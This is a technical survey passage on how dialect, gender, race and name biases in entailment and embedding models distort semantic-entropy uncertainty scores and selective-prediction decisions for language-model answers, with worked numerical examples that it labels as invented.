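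Replacing the entailment model with a general-purpose language model might not avoid the problem. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took multiple-choice questions that language models had answered correctly in standard English and rephrased them in other dialects. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, accuracy fell by 7 to 20 percentage points for African American and Singaporean English. Using only questions the models had already answered correctly exaggerates the drop somewhat, because some of those answers were lucky guesses. The study tested question answering, so it is still unclear how much dialect affects the same models when they judge entailment.

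## Social and name bias in embedding similarity

An embedding model encodes each answer separately as a vector, so a group word can affect the comparison only by changing the direction of one or both vectors.

### How an association becomes a difference in similarity

Embedding models usually start from language models, which learn by predicting words from the words around them. Words that appear in similar surroundings get similar vectors. If "she" appears near "nurse" in the training text more often than "he" does, the vector for "she" will usually be closer to the vector for "nurse". *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, 2023) cites evidence that the link between female words and female-dominated occupations is much stronger in text than in the workforce.

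Many embedding models average the vectors of a text's tokens, so the text's vector inherits part of the association. Let u be the vector of a text, u′ its vector after a counterfactual swap, and v the vector of a second text. If all three have length 1, then

cos(u′, v) − cos(u, v) = (u′ − u) · v.

Changing "he" to "she" in a text moves its embedding towards whatever the model associates with women, which tends to make it more similar to the embedding of a text about a nurse and less similar to that of a text about a carpenter.

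Sampled answers to one question usually mention the same people, so swapping a name usually changes both of the answers being compared. Their similarity changes only if the swap changes the angle between their vectors. Suppose the vectors are 30 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.87. If the swap turns both vectors by 40 degrees in the same direction, they stay 30 degrees apart, so the similarity is unchanged even though the model is very sensitive to the name. If it turns one vector by 40 degrees and the other by 55, the angle could grow to 45 degrees. The similarity would then be 0.71, and a cut-off of 0.75 would separate two answers that it had previously grouped together.

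Early tests of embeddings measured the associations themselves. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published in 2017, adapts a psychological test of implicit bias. For a word t and two lists of attribute words, A and B, it computes

s(t, A, B) = average of cos(t, a) over A − average of cos(t, b) over B.

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) can score a word by its average similarity to career words minus its average similarity to family words. If "he" has similarities of 0.6 and 0.7 to two career words and of 0.2 and 0.1 to two family words, its score is 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5. WEAT then takes the difference between the average scores of male and female words and divides it by the scores' standard deviation. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), from 2019, extends this to sentences by putting each word into a bland template such as "This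 is…".

These tests can give false confidence. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak simulated unbiased data and often got results that looked like bias, because the usual calculation treats averages as if they were single observations and the word lists are short. WEAT and SEAT also don't compare answers with each other, so a high score doesn't show how much a group word would change the similarity between two answers.

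### Pairs that differ only in "she" or "he"

*BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) is closer to uncertainty scoring because it tests evaluation metrics, which are software for judging whether two texts have the same meaning. Developers of translation and summarisation systems use these metrics to compare a system's output (the candidate) with a text written by a person (the reference). Older metrics count shared words or characters, while newer ones use pretrained language models and so can recognise a paraphrase.

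The researchers wrote pairs of candidates that differ only in the words that identify a group. Both candidates in a pair share a reference that doesn't identify the group. One reference is "The carpenter made a desk for the clerk because the clerk needed a desk". One candidate replaces the second "the clerk" with "she" and the other with "he". The reference doesn't specify the clerk's gender, so the two candidates should get the same score. On a scale from 0 to 100, BERTScore gave 70.1 to the candidate with "she" and 38.9 to the one with "he". All five metrics based on language models scored the candidate with "she" higher, by 4.9 to 31.3 points.

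The metric MoverScore matches words in the candidate to words in the reference, and these visible matches show where such a preference can come from. In an example about a nurse, it matched "she" to "nurse" but "he" to "the".

The full test has 396 pairs for gender, taken from a collection of sentences about occupations, and 547 pairs for race, religion, physical appearance, age and socioeconomic status. For these five attributes, the researchers started from crowdsourced stereotypes and made the references by deleting or generalising the group word, so that "old people" became "people". They rescaled each metric's scores so that the lowest score on a dataset became 0 and the highest became 100. For N pairs with rescaled scores Ŝᵢ,₁ and Ŝᵢ,₂, they defined

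Bias = (1/N) Σ |Ŝᵢ,₁ − Ŝᵢ,₂|.

The table gives the results for three word-overlap metrics and the five metrics based on language models. The name in brackets is the underlying language model.

| Metric | Gender | Race | Religion | Appearance | Age | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 2.35 | 2.79 |
| chrF (shared character sequences) | 1.23 | 1.89 | 1.44 | 1.57 | 3.43 | 3.46 |
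| METEOR (looser word matching) | 1.08 | 2.79 | 4.08 | 3.41 | 6.03 | 5.46 |
| BERTScore (RoBERTa-large) | 6.99 | 2.59 | 4.63 | 7.94 | 8.23 | 7.40 |
| MoverScore (DistilBERT) | 13.24 | 3.35 | 9.67 | 4.94 | 7.24 | 8.59 |
| BLEURT (RemBERT) | 20.93 | 4.21 | 17.12 | 8.84 | 16.52 | 12.93 |
| PRISM (its own translation model) | 7.13 | 1.97 | 6.79 | 7.48 | 6.69 | 4.85 |
| BARTScore (BART-large) | 9.47 | 1.67 | 4.70 | 6.38 | 3.83 | 3.47 |

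For gender, the two candidates' scores differ by 7 to 21 points on the metrics based on language models, but by less than 1.3 points on every word-overlap metric. The contrast is much weaker for race, where METEOR, a word-overlap metric, has a larger difference than three of the five metrics based on language models.

A metric's bias depended more on how it compares texts than on its language model. BERTScore and MoverScore match word vectors, while BLEURT adds a layer trained to predict human ratings. With the same language model, BERT-base, the average bias over the six attributes was 6.0 for BERTScore, 7.6 for MoverScore and 15.2 for BLEURT. BERTScore's average stayed between 5.1 and 6.3 when its language model was changed. The researchers suspect that BLEURT picked up extra bias from its training on ratings. The effect of the comparison method is less clear for gender alone, where BERTScore's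 bias ranged from 3.8 with RoBERTa-base to 8.7 with BERT-base. Still, a developer who tests only a metric's language model could miss bias that enters at the comparison step.

Seven points means 7% of the range of a metric's scores on these sentences, so the points don't translate directly into cosine similarity. The range may be narrow because every candidate is nearly a copy of its reference. Each metric also has its own range, which makes the rescaled scores harder to compare between metrics.

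The formula uses absolute differences, so it counts random sensitivity to wording as well as consistent preferences. The researchers chose it deliberately, arguing that a metric that favours the stereotype half the time and the opposite half the time is still unfair to the individual texts. For a group gap, however, the average signed difference matters more, because errors that cancel out leave neither group with higher scores overall. When the researchers counted only the average preference for the stereotyped candidate, BERTScore's gender figure fell from 7.0 to 4.4 and MoverScore's from 13.2 to 1.7. The word-overlap metrics were all about 0.2 or below. A metric that always preferred "he" would still get a signed figure near zero, because the stereotype is "she" for some jobs and "he" for others.

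The test also changes only one side of the comparison. That matches a case where one sampled answer says "the clerk" and another says "she", but not the more common case where all the answers use the same pronoun.

### Changing the names in a plot

Names can affect similarity even when no stereotype is involved. Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, took short plot summaries of films and books and replaced the names of people and countries with random ones. They made 20 versions of each summary and calculated the cosine similarity of all 190 pairs of versions. The plot was the same in every version, so they argue the similarity should be close to 1.

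Across 14 embedding models, the average was between 0.68 and 0.89. Google's Gemini embedding model had the highest average, 0.89 on both films and books. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large averaged 0.78 on films and 0.80 on books. The search model msmarco-distilbert-cos-v5 had the lowest average.

Names can outweigh content in similarity scores. In one story, Alejandro examines an injured bird and gives it food. A second story has almost the same plot in different words, but the character is Jelani. In a third, Alejandro tracks the injured bird and eats it. Thirteen of the 14 models rated the two Alejandro stories as more similar than the two stories in which the bird is fed. With text-embedding-3-large, the similarity was 0.81 for the Alejandro pair and 0.74 for the feeding pair. The exception was Gemini, which scored the feeding pair slightly higher, at 0.86 to 0.85.

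The Jelani story also changes most of the wording, so it alone doesn't show that the name is responsible. Manchanda and Shivaswamy tested this with ten sets of three texts. Each set has an original, a paraphrase with new names, and a text with a different meaning that keeps the original names. They measured AUROC, here the probability that a paraphrase gets a higher similarity score than a text with a different meaning. Thirteen models scored between 0.07 and 0.36, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and Gemini scored 0.71. When all the texts in a set used the same names, every model scored at least 0.92. The sample is small, but the change is large, and the comparison isolates the effect of the names.

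These results show sensitivity to names in general, not a disadvantage for a particular group. The effect remained when only people's names changed and all the names came from one country. Across twelve models and names from Spain, France or India, average similarities ranged from 0.75 to 0.93.

The same data weakly suggest group differences. In eight of the twelve models, versions with Indian names were less similar to one another than versions with Spanish names, by up to 0.045. In the other four, they were more similar, by up to 0.049. The paper doesn't describe matching the name lists by how common or varied the names are, so the lists themselves may explain some of this. Because the direction varies by model, the results also don't provide a single ranking of groups that could be applied to a scoring model.

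The experiment compares each version with one that has different names. If a question is about Alejandro, the sampled answers will normally all be about him, so a model could be very sensitive to his name without separating them. The risk for a scoring model is often that a shared name can make answers with different content look alike, as it did for the two Alejandro stories, and cause a false merge. If a question asks for an invented story or example, the answers would more often have different names, and the sensitivity could then cause false splits.

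### When the name is the answer

A drop in similarity after a name change is sometimes correct. Manchanda and Shivaswamy study similarity of theme, so for them a story about a man who wins the lottery in Belgium should match the same story set in France. Uncertainty scores, however, are usually about facts. If the question is which country declared independence from France in 1804, the scoring model should treat "Haiti" and "Ghana" as different answers. Manchanda and Shivaswamy propose removing names before the comparison, which would erase this difference, and they say that the method is unsuitable where identity matters.

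A counterfactual swap has to change a name everywhere it appears. If Jelani replaces Alejandro in the question and in every answer, two answers that agreed before should still agree, and two that conflicted should still conflict. Even if the names belong to real people and the swap may make a true statement false, it doesn't change whether two answers agree. If the name is the answer, replacing it in only one of the answers changes the meaning, so a lower similarity is not evidence of bias.

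### Rare names and poorer countries

The most detailed evidence on group differences concerns how often names appear in training text. *Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) found that the number of times a country's name appears in BERT's training text correlates strongly with the size of its economy (0.82), and that BERT distinguishes less well between countries that appear rarely. France had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with 21 other countries, while Haiti reached that level with 59. An earlier paper, *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021), likewise reports that the names of North American and European countries are more distinct from one another than those of South American and African countries.

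A cut-off of 0.7 would thus confuse Haiti with nearly three times as many countries as it would France. If a scoring model had this weakness, it would be more likely to merge conflicting answers that name poorer countries. The uncertainty score would then be too low when the answering model's answers varied between those countries.

The average effect is much smaller than the comparison between France and Haiti suggests. Average similarity was 0.610 among the rarest tenth of country names and 0.582 among the most common tenth. Frequency explained only 8% of the variation in how similar a country is to all the others, and 9% when every name appeared in identical sentences.

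The direction of the difference can also depend on how a name's embedding is computed. BERT splits some rare names into pieces. These split names were more similar to one another than unsplit names were when the pieces were averaged (0.668 against 0.628), but less similar when only the first piece was used (0.589 against 0.625).

Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, suggest why frequency matters. BERT's vectors for a common word vary more from sentence to sentence than those for a rare one, so the similarity between two uses of a common word is often too low. The researchers tested this on pairs of sentences that use the same word, in either the same sense or different senses. For the most common tenth of words, people judged that 54% of the pairs had the same sense, but a cut-off of 0.8 on cosine similarity accepted only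 25%. Adding frequency to the calculation raised the share of variation in human similarity ratings that their model explained only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

First names follow a similar pattern. In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) labelled 3,757 US first names by the race and gender of most people who have them. In Wikipedia, the median white man's name appeared 28,455 times and the median Black woman's name 1,566 times. BERT had a single token for 62% of white men's names, 56% of Black men's, 31% of white women's and 8% of Black women's. These shares vary by model; GPT-2 had a single token for 54% of Black women's names.

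To test how a name's frequency affects its vectors, the researchers took 1,000 Reddit comments containing the name "Taylor" and replaced it with each of the other names. They then measured how similar each name's vectors were across the 1,000 comments. Rarer names tended to have more similar vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between frequency and similarity in the BERT layer that best captured word meaning. In that layer, the average similarity was 0.84 for names that BERT splits into multiple tokens and 0.77 for single-token names. All four language models they tested showed the same pattern of rarer names having more similar vectors.

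Wolfe and Caliskan concluded that the models had overfitted rare names, tying them too closely to the few contexts where they appeared in the training text. Part of the evidence for this no longer holds. Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reports that a coding error affected the measurement of how much a name's vector changes between layers, and that the correlation with frequency could not be shown after the correction. The erratum does not change the finding about similarity across comments.

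If these effects carry over to whole answers, two answers containing a rare name would look more alike than two containing a common name, because a rare name's vector changes less with the surrounding text. Conflicting answers about someone with a rare name would then be merged more often and get too low an uncertainty score. The system would therefore show users too many wrong answers about people with rare names, which is a different harm from the more obvious one of withholding too many correct answers about a minority group.

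That prediction needs testing because the measurements cover only single-word vectors in general language models. SimCSE and LaBSE are further trained to compare whole sentences, which could weaken or reverse the effect of frequency.

### Embedding models tested in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent research on group bias in embeddings concerns hiring, where software ranks candidates by how similar their résumés are to a job description. Wilson and Caliskan simulated this process with several large embedding models in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). Their later summary, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), reports significant gender and racial discrimination in some systems, especially against Black men.

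A tiny difference in similarity can change a ranking, because only the order counts. It can also move a pair of answers across a cut-off in an uncertainty score, but only if the pair's similarity is already close to the cut-off. The size of the difference therefore matters as well as its statistical significance.

*Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) measured the size of this bias in six embedding models, including LaBSE, which some researchers already use as a scoring model. One of the tests compares a sentence containing a gap with a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped way of filling it. The bias is the average similarity to the stereotyped option minus the average similarity to the anti-stereotyped one. For LaBSE, the bias was 0.006 for race, which was statistically significant, and smaller and not significant for profession, gender and religion. Across all six models, the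 significant differences ranged from 0.006 to 0.013.

With LaBSE and a cut-off of 0.75, a shift of 0.006 changes the decision only for pairs within 0.006 of the cut-off, so it would affect few answers unless many similarities cluster there. But 0.006 is an average, and the shift could be larger for particular groups or sentences. Six of Yadav's 24 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one. The religion test had only 79 examples, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

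The same study shows that such findings depend heavily on the analysis. Training an embedding model called E5 to imitate another model's output lowered the average similarity between men's and women's biographies within each profession from 0.78 to 0.60, which looks like a large increase in gender bias. After Yadav removed general features of the vectors, such as their common average direction, the change was unstable and sometimes reversed. The study also doesn't compare this similarity with that between two men's biographies, so a model that spreads all biographies further apart would look more biased even if it ignored gender.

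In many languages, job titles have masculine and feminine forms. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (2025) searched for matching titles using one form and then the other. Every model tested gave different results for the two forms, and the differences tended to be largest in German. Tokenisation may account for part of the gap, because the two forms are spelled differently. The cause matters little for a scoring model, because answers about women in these languages will contain the feminine forms regardless.

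Larger embedding models aren't reliably fairer. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) finds that models of similar size differ widely in gender fairness in hiring searches, and that design and training data seem to matter more than size. Longer queries generally made the rankings more stable when the gendered words changed, but their effect on which gender benefited varied between models. Some uncertainty methods encode each answer together with its question. This lengthens the text, so it might reduce random shifts in similarity without removing a consistent preference for one group.

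## How a biased comparison changes the score and the decision

### What one wrong comparison does to the entropy

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) and Raveendran and colleagues both point out that the answering model looks less certain than it is when answers with the same meaning are separated (a *false split*), and more certain than it is when answers with different meanings are grouped together (a *false merge*).

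A basic property of entropy gives the size of the change. Suppose a group holds a share p of the answers, and a false split divides that group into fractions q and 1 − q. The entropy then rises by exactly

ΔH = p × h(q), where h(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q).

A false merge of two groups lowers the entropy by the same formula, with p as their combined share.

Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0. If the scoring model wrongly splits off one of them (p = 1, q = 0.1), the entropy rises to 0.33 nats. An even split into two groups of five raises it to 0.69. If the answering model instead gives two answers with different meanings five times each, the correct entropy is 0.69. A scoring model that merges the two groups lowers it to 0, the same score as perfect agreement.

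| Sizes of the groups after the comparison | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| 8, 2 | 0.50 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.64 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 |

With ten equally weighted answers, no score between 0 and 0.33 is possible, so one false split raises the score of a fully consistent set above any threshold in that range.

One false split can raise entropy by more than the real difference between right and wrong answers. On questions about popular misconceptions, Cho and colleagues measured an average entropy of 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, using five samples per question. If the five answers are weighted equally, wrongly splitting one from the other four adds 0.50 nats, about nine times the difference between those averages. This comparison is rough, because the spread they report is too small for equally weighted answers. They probably weighted answers by probability,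 in which case splitting off an improbable answer adds less.

### Two groups with different false-split rates

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the answering model is equally reliable about groups A and B, and all ten of its answers to each question agree. The program compares each of the other nine answers with the first one. The scoring model wrongly splits a pair 2% of the time when the text is about group A and 10% of the time when it is about group B, and the errors are independent of each other. The chance of at least one false split is then

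1 − 0.98⁹ = 17% for group A, and
1 − 0.90⁹ = 61% for group B.

Any split raises the entropy to at least 0.33 nats, so a threshold of 0.3 nats flags sound content about group B 3.7 times as often as sound content about group A. The average scores are about 0.06 nats for group A and 0.25 nats for group B, though the correct score is 0 in every case.

Raising the threshold reduces the number of wrong flags for both groups, but it makes the ratio between them worse.

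| Threshold (nats) | Sound answers flagged, group A | Sound answers flagged, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 61% | 3.7 |
| 0.4 | 1.3% | 23% | 17 |
| 0.55 | 0.09% | 7.0% | about 80 |

At a threshold of 0.4 nats, it takes at least two misjudged answers to flag a set, and two errors in one set are much rarer for group A. The difference between the groups shrinks from 45 to 7 percentage points over the same range. Whether a higher threshold is fairer therefore depends on whether one compares the groups by difference or by ratio. A higher threshold also leaves more real disagreement unflagged.

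A developer who looks only at totals may miss the difference between the groups. If group B makes up 10% of the content, the overall rate of wrong flags at 0.3 nats is 21%, fairly close to group A's rate. In that case, group B accounts for 29% of the wrong flags.

Independence is the least realistic assumption here. All nine comparisons share the first answer, so if its wording is awkward, several are likely to fail together. In the extreme case where they all fail or none do, the flag rates drop to 2% and 10%. Positively correlated errors would typically put the rates between these figures and the 17% and 61% above, with group B still flagged more often.

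An overall false-split rate of 10% is plausible. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* compared a DeBERTa entailment model's groupings with a person's labels. When the person judged that all the answers to a question shared one meaning, the model grouped 89% of pairs together and falsely split the other 11%. The check did not compare demographic groups, so it is not evidence that their rates differ by as much as 2% and 10%. A smaller difference would still matter. In the dialect tests by Ziems and colleagues, single features of African American English caused missed entailments in about 1% to 3% of all pairs. If such a feature raised the false-split rate from 2% to 4%, the share of consistent answer sets with at least one split would rise from 17% to 31%.

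### Scores that average the similarities

The arithmetic is simpler for the score that subtracts the average cosine similarity of all pairs from 1. If the scoring model lowers the similarity of every pair of answers about one group by δ, the score rises by δ. Averaging over the 45 pairs from ten answers reduces random errors, but it does not reduce an error that has the same sign in every pair.

How many answers this affects depends on where the threshold sits. Suppose, again for illustration, that scores for sound answers about group A follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.03, and the system flags anything above 0.15. It flags about 5% of them. If similarities are lower by 0.03 for group B, the mean score is 0.13 and the system flags 25%. Even a shift of 0.006, the size of the racial bias that Yadav measured in the embedding model LaBSE, would raise the rate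 from 4.8% to 7.1%. (Yadav compared stereotyped with anti-stereotyped sentences, so the figure may not carry over to pairs of answers.)

An uncertainty score can use an entailment model's probabilities directly or first apply a cut-off to each pair of answers. With a cut-off, a small bias in the probabilities would affect the score only through pairs close to the cut-off. Hoche and colleagues describe kernel language entropy, which keeps the probabilities and uses them as the weights of links between answers. A bias that lowers a probability from 0.95 to 0.85 changes this score, but it does not change ordinary semantic entropy if the cut-off is 0.5.

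*Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) found a similarity gap outside uncertainty scoring, in a comparison of language models' summaries of life-story interviews with the interviews themselves. Word overlap was similar across demographic groups, but for one model, BERTScore, which compares word vectors, was higher for white men than for Black men and women. The scores alone can't show whether the summaries lost more of the Black interviewees' meaning or BERTScore rated equally good summaries differently.

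### Which way the score moves

A biased scoring model can make content about minorities look less reliable through false splits, where it treats answers with the same meaning as different. This can happen when a dialect feature causes the model to miss an entailment, or when answers add different amounts of detail to the main point. Pishehvar and colleagues found a false split in a case with no demographic element. When asked for the capital of Australia, their model correctly named Canberra in nearly every sample but often added invented details. The entailment model treated these additions as differences in meaning, and the normalised entropy was near its maximum of 1.

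False merges lower the uncertainty score instead. Suppose a story has two colleagues, a female engineer and a male secretary, and the question is which of them took the notes. Half the sampled answers are "the woman" and half are "the secretary". These answers conflict because they refer to different people. A scoring model that links secretaries with women may label each answer as entailing the other and merge them, which lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0. With embedding models, a rare name that appears in every answer may also cause false merges by making the embeddings of conflicting answers more similar.

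The two errors can also occur together for the same group. Suppose half the questions about a group have consistent answers, with a true entropy of 0, and half have evenly divided answers, with a true entropy of 0.69. The average is 0.35. If false splits raise the first figure to 0.15 and false merges lower the second to 0.54, the average is still 0.35. A comparison of average scores between groups would show no gap, even though the score has become much worse at separating sound from unsound content about this group. The comparison therefore has to treat consistent and inconsistent answer sets separately.

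### When a shared group word cancels out

A group word that appears in every answer doesn't affect the similarity between embeddings if it rotates all the vectors in the same way. An entailment model reads both texts at once, and its training doesn't guarantee that shared text will have no effect. Pishehvar and colleagues at first put every answer in a template that included the question. The template was the same for both answers and didn't change their meaning, but it lowered the entailment probabilities and raised the entropy, even when the answers had almost identical wording. They attribute this to the format, which was unlike the sentences in the entailment model's training data, and now omit the template by default. A name or a dialect passage in the question is less unusual than a template, but it would reach the model in the same way, as text shared by both answers.

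If the comparison leaves out the question, the group word can't bias it unless the answers repeat that word. However, when Hoche and colleagues retrained their encoder without the question, its AUROC fell in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, from an average of 0.759 to 0.742.

The effect of a group word can't cancel out if the answers refer to the person in different ways. Suppose the answers to a question about a male nurse include "He called the doctor" and "The nurse called the doctor". Entailment models often infer "woman" from "nurse" and treat "man" as a contradiction, so this pair is more likely to be falsely split than the same pair with "She". Here the stereotype raises the uncertainty score for content about a man. With a carpenter, it would probably raise the score for content about a woman instead, so a developer can't use the demographic group alone to predict who is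 at a disadvantage.

### How the grouping rule changes the result

The two-way entailment rule reduces false merges but increases false splits. Suppose the model misses a true entailment with probability e in each direction, independently. The rule then wrongly splits the pair with probability 1 − (1 − e)², which is nearly double e when e is small. An error rate of 1% per direction becomes about 2% per pair, and 5% becomes nearly 10%, so the rates in the example with groups A and B could come from a difference of four percentage points per direction. A false merge requires a false entailment in both directions. If each occurs 10% of the time, also independently, the rule wrongly merges the pair only 1% of the time. The rule therefore protects well against stereotyped inferences that run in only one direction.

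Similarly, a higher entailment cut-off for each comparison produces more false splits and fewer false merges. Pishehvar and colleagues tested only a cut-off of 0.5. For embedding models, *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* varied the maximum cosine distance allowed between neighbouring answers. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 reduced agreement with the human grouping from 82% to 66% of pairs on questions whose answers had several meanings, presumably because the looser limit merged many of those meanings.

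The order of the answers also matters if the scoring model's judgments are not transitive. Suppose there are five short answers, four long ones, and one of medium length. The scoring model matches the medium answer with all the others but never matches a short answer with a long one. If the program starts with the medium answer, all ten answers form one group and the entropy is 0. If it starts with a short answer, the groups have six and four members, and the entropy is 0.67. If it starts with a long answer, the groups have five members each, and the entropy is 0.69.

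Effects this large seem to be uncommon overall. *Functional Entropy* (2026), which groups computer programs by what they do, shuffled the ten samples for each problem ten times and recomputed its scores. The correlation between runs was above 0.82 in all twelve settings and above 0.94 in ten of them. However, this result may not hold for prose, and scores could still change a lot for a small part of the data even when the average correlation is high. Averaging over all pairs avoids the dependence on order.

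Some methods use a different grouping rule, which changes the dominant error. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for questions about images, links every pair of answers that entail each other and puts all answers connected by a chain of links in one group. Under this rule, independent errors very rarely split ten agreeing answers. To separate one answer from the rest, the scoring model would have to misjudge its comparison with all nine others. At group B's rate of 10% per pair, this would happen about once in a hundred million sets, compared with a 61% chance of a split when the program compares answers only with the first one.

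False merges, however, become far more damaging. If the answers divide evenly between two meanings, 25 pairs contain one answer of each meaning, and a single false link in any of those pairs joins the two groups and lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0. At a false-merge rate of 1% per pair, this happens to 22% of such sets. When the program compares answers only with the first member of a group, one false merge puts one answer in the wrong group, and the entropy falls only to 0.67. *HEDGE* also filters out contradictions, which should prevent some of these merges. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) groups factual claims by an intermediate rule. A claim joins a group if it and at least one member entail each other, and the method breaks up large groups afterwards.

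A system can also limit the effect of biased comparisons by making fewer of them. *Anchor and Check* (2026) compares one main answer, the anchor, with a few others, so wrongly merging two answers affects the score only if one of them is the anchor. In the paper's tests on two sets of short-answer questions, replacing exact text matching with a small entailment model lowered AUROC by 1.1 to 2.6 points for every method based on agreement. A scoring model can therefore introduce more error than it removes when answers are very short.

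### Why abstaining can widen gaps

An uncertainty score can harm people only when a system acts on it, usually by withholding uncertain answers. This practice is commonly called *selective prediction* (*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, 2026). Developers generally judge it by overall accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues, for instance, measure the accuracy of the answers that remain after the system refuses the questions with the highest entropy, averaged over many thresholds. Such an average can rise while one group's results get worse.

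Jones, Sagawa and colleagues showed this for classifiers in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). They trained ordinary models on five datasets in which an attribute correlates with the label but doesn't determine it. In the CelebA photos, for example, blond hair correlates with being female. They defined a group for each combination of label and attribute. The worst group was the one with the lowest accuracy before any abstention. In CelebA this was blond men, who appeared in 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos. The researchers then raised the confidence threshold step by step and recorded each group's accuracy on the remaining predictions.

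| Dataset | Task | Attribute | Accuracy of the worst group as abstention increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (202,599 photos) | Blond hair or not | Gender | Falls |
| CivilComments (448,000 comments) | Toxic or not | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| Waterbirds (11,788 photos) | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device (156,848 X-rays) | Fluid around the lung or not | Support device, such as a chest tube | Mixed |
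| MultiNLI (412,349 sentence pairs) | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, abstaining on half of all pairs raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. The pattern was similar when confidence was measured instead by randomly switching off parts of the network and checking how much the prediction varied.

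Abstaining on uncertain cases can raise overall accuracy while lowering accuracy for the worst group, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model gets 810 of 900 cases right in a large group and 40 of 100 in a small one, for an overall accuracy of 85%. The system then abstains on its least confident cases. In the large group, it drops 90 right and 50 wrong predictions, leaving 720 right out of 760, or 95%. In the small group, it drops 20 right and 15 wrong predictions, leaving 20 right out of 65. Overall accuracy rises to 90%, but the small group's accuracy falls from 40% to 31% because the model was more confident in that group when it was wrong.

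Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with the *margin*, which equals the model's confidence when a prediction is right and minus the confidence when it is wrong. A threshold τ removes the predictions whose margins lie between −τ and τ. If F(x) is the share of predictions with a margin of at most x, the accuracy of the rest is

A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)).

One theorem shows that for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions, including the bell curve, accuracy rises steadily with τ if it starts at 50% or more and falls steadily if it starts lower. This fits CelebA, where the model got fewer than half of the blond men right. The worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device started above 50% but had mixed results. The theorem doesn't cover them because their margins have a long tail of confident errors and so aren't symmetric.

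The researchers also asked whether the worst-performing groups got at least a fair share of the benefit. They built a reference that makes the same numbers of right and wrong predictions at each threshold but picks them without regard to group. The real systems did substantially worse than this reference on the worst-performing groups. The gaps shrank considerably when the researchers trained the models to minimise the error of the group with the highest error. This method needs group labels for the training data.

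The study's results apply to language models only by analogy. Its classifiers supplied their own confidence, with no second model to compare answers, and only two of the five attributes concern social groups. The gaps between groups also started from unequal accuracy, whereas a biased scoring model can create a gap even if the answering model is equally accurate for every group.

### Withheld answers and missed errors

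A last invented example combines the two kinds of error. The answering model gets 1,000 questions about each of three groups. For each group, it gives the right answer all ten times on 800 questions, while on the other 200 its answers divide evenly and its main answer is wrong. The system withholds any answer with an uncertainty score above 0.3 nats. The false-split rates are still 2% for group A and 10% for group B, and the rate for group C is also 2%. False merges hide the disagreement in 5% of the wrong cases for groups A and B and in 30% for group C.

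| | Group A | Group B (more false splits) | Group C (more false merges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers shown | 667 | 310 | 667 |
| Right answers withheld | 133 | 490 | 133 |
| Wrong answers shown | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Share of shown answers that are right | 98.5% | 96.9% | 91.7% |

The filter raises the overall accuracy of the answers users see from 80% to 95%, but people who ask about group B lose most of the correct information the model had. The answers they do see are still slightly less accurate than those about group A. False splits also don't help distinguish repeated errors from correct answers, because a false split is no more likely when the answering model gives the same wrong answer ten times than when it repeats a right one.

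Depending on the system, a wrongly flagged answer may lead to a refusal, a needless warning or a delay while a person reviews it. Some systems instead pass uncertain questions to a larger model. Pishehvar and colleagues call such an escalation wasted if the small model was already right, and harmful if the large model then gets the question wrong. On a set of school maths problems, with 56% of questions escalated, 13.5% of the escalations were wasted and 4.3% were harmful. If answers about one group had more false splits, more of the correct answers about that group would be exposed to wasted and harmful escalations.

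Errors about group C are harder to notice because the system shows the wrong answer without a warning. A user who has learned that doubtful answers carry warnings may trust the answer more because it has none. Complaints about refusals can alert a developer to the problem with group B, but someone has to check answers that looked fine to find the problem with group C.

A biased filter can also disadvantage people outside the group in the text. A doctor who asks about a patient with a rare name gets the less reliable filter whatever the doctor's own background, and the patient bears the consequences. If the dialect of the question causes the errors, they directly affect the person asking.

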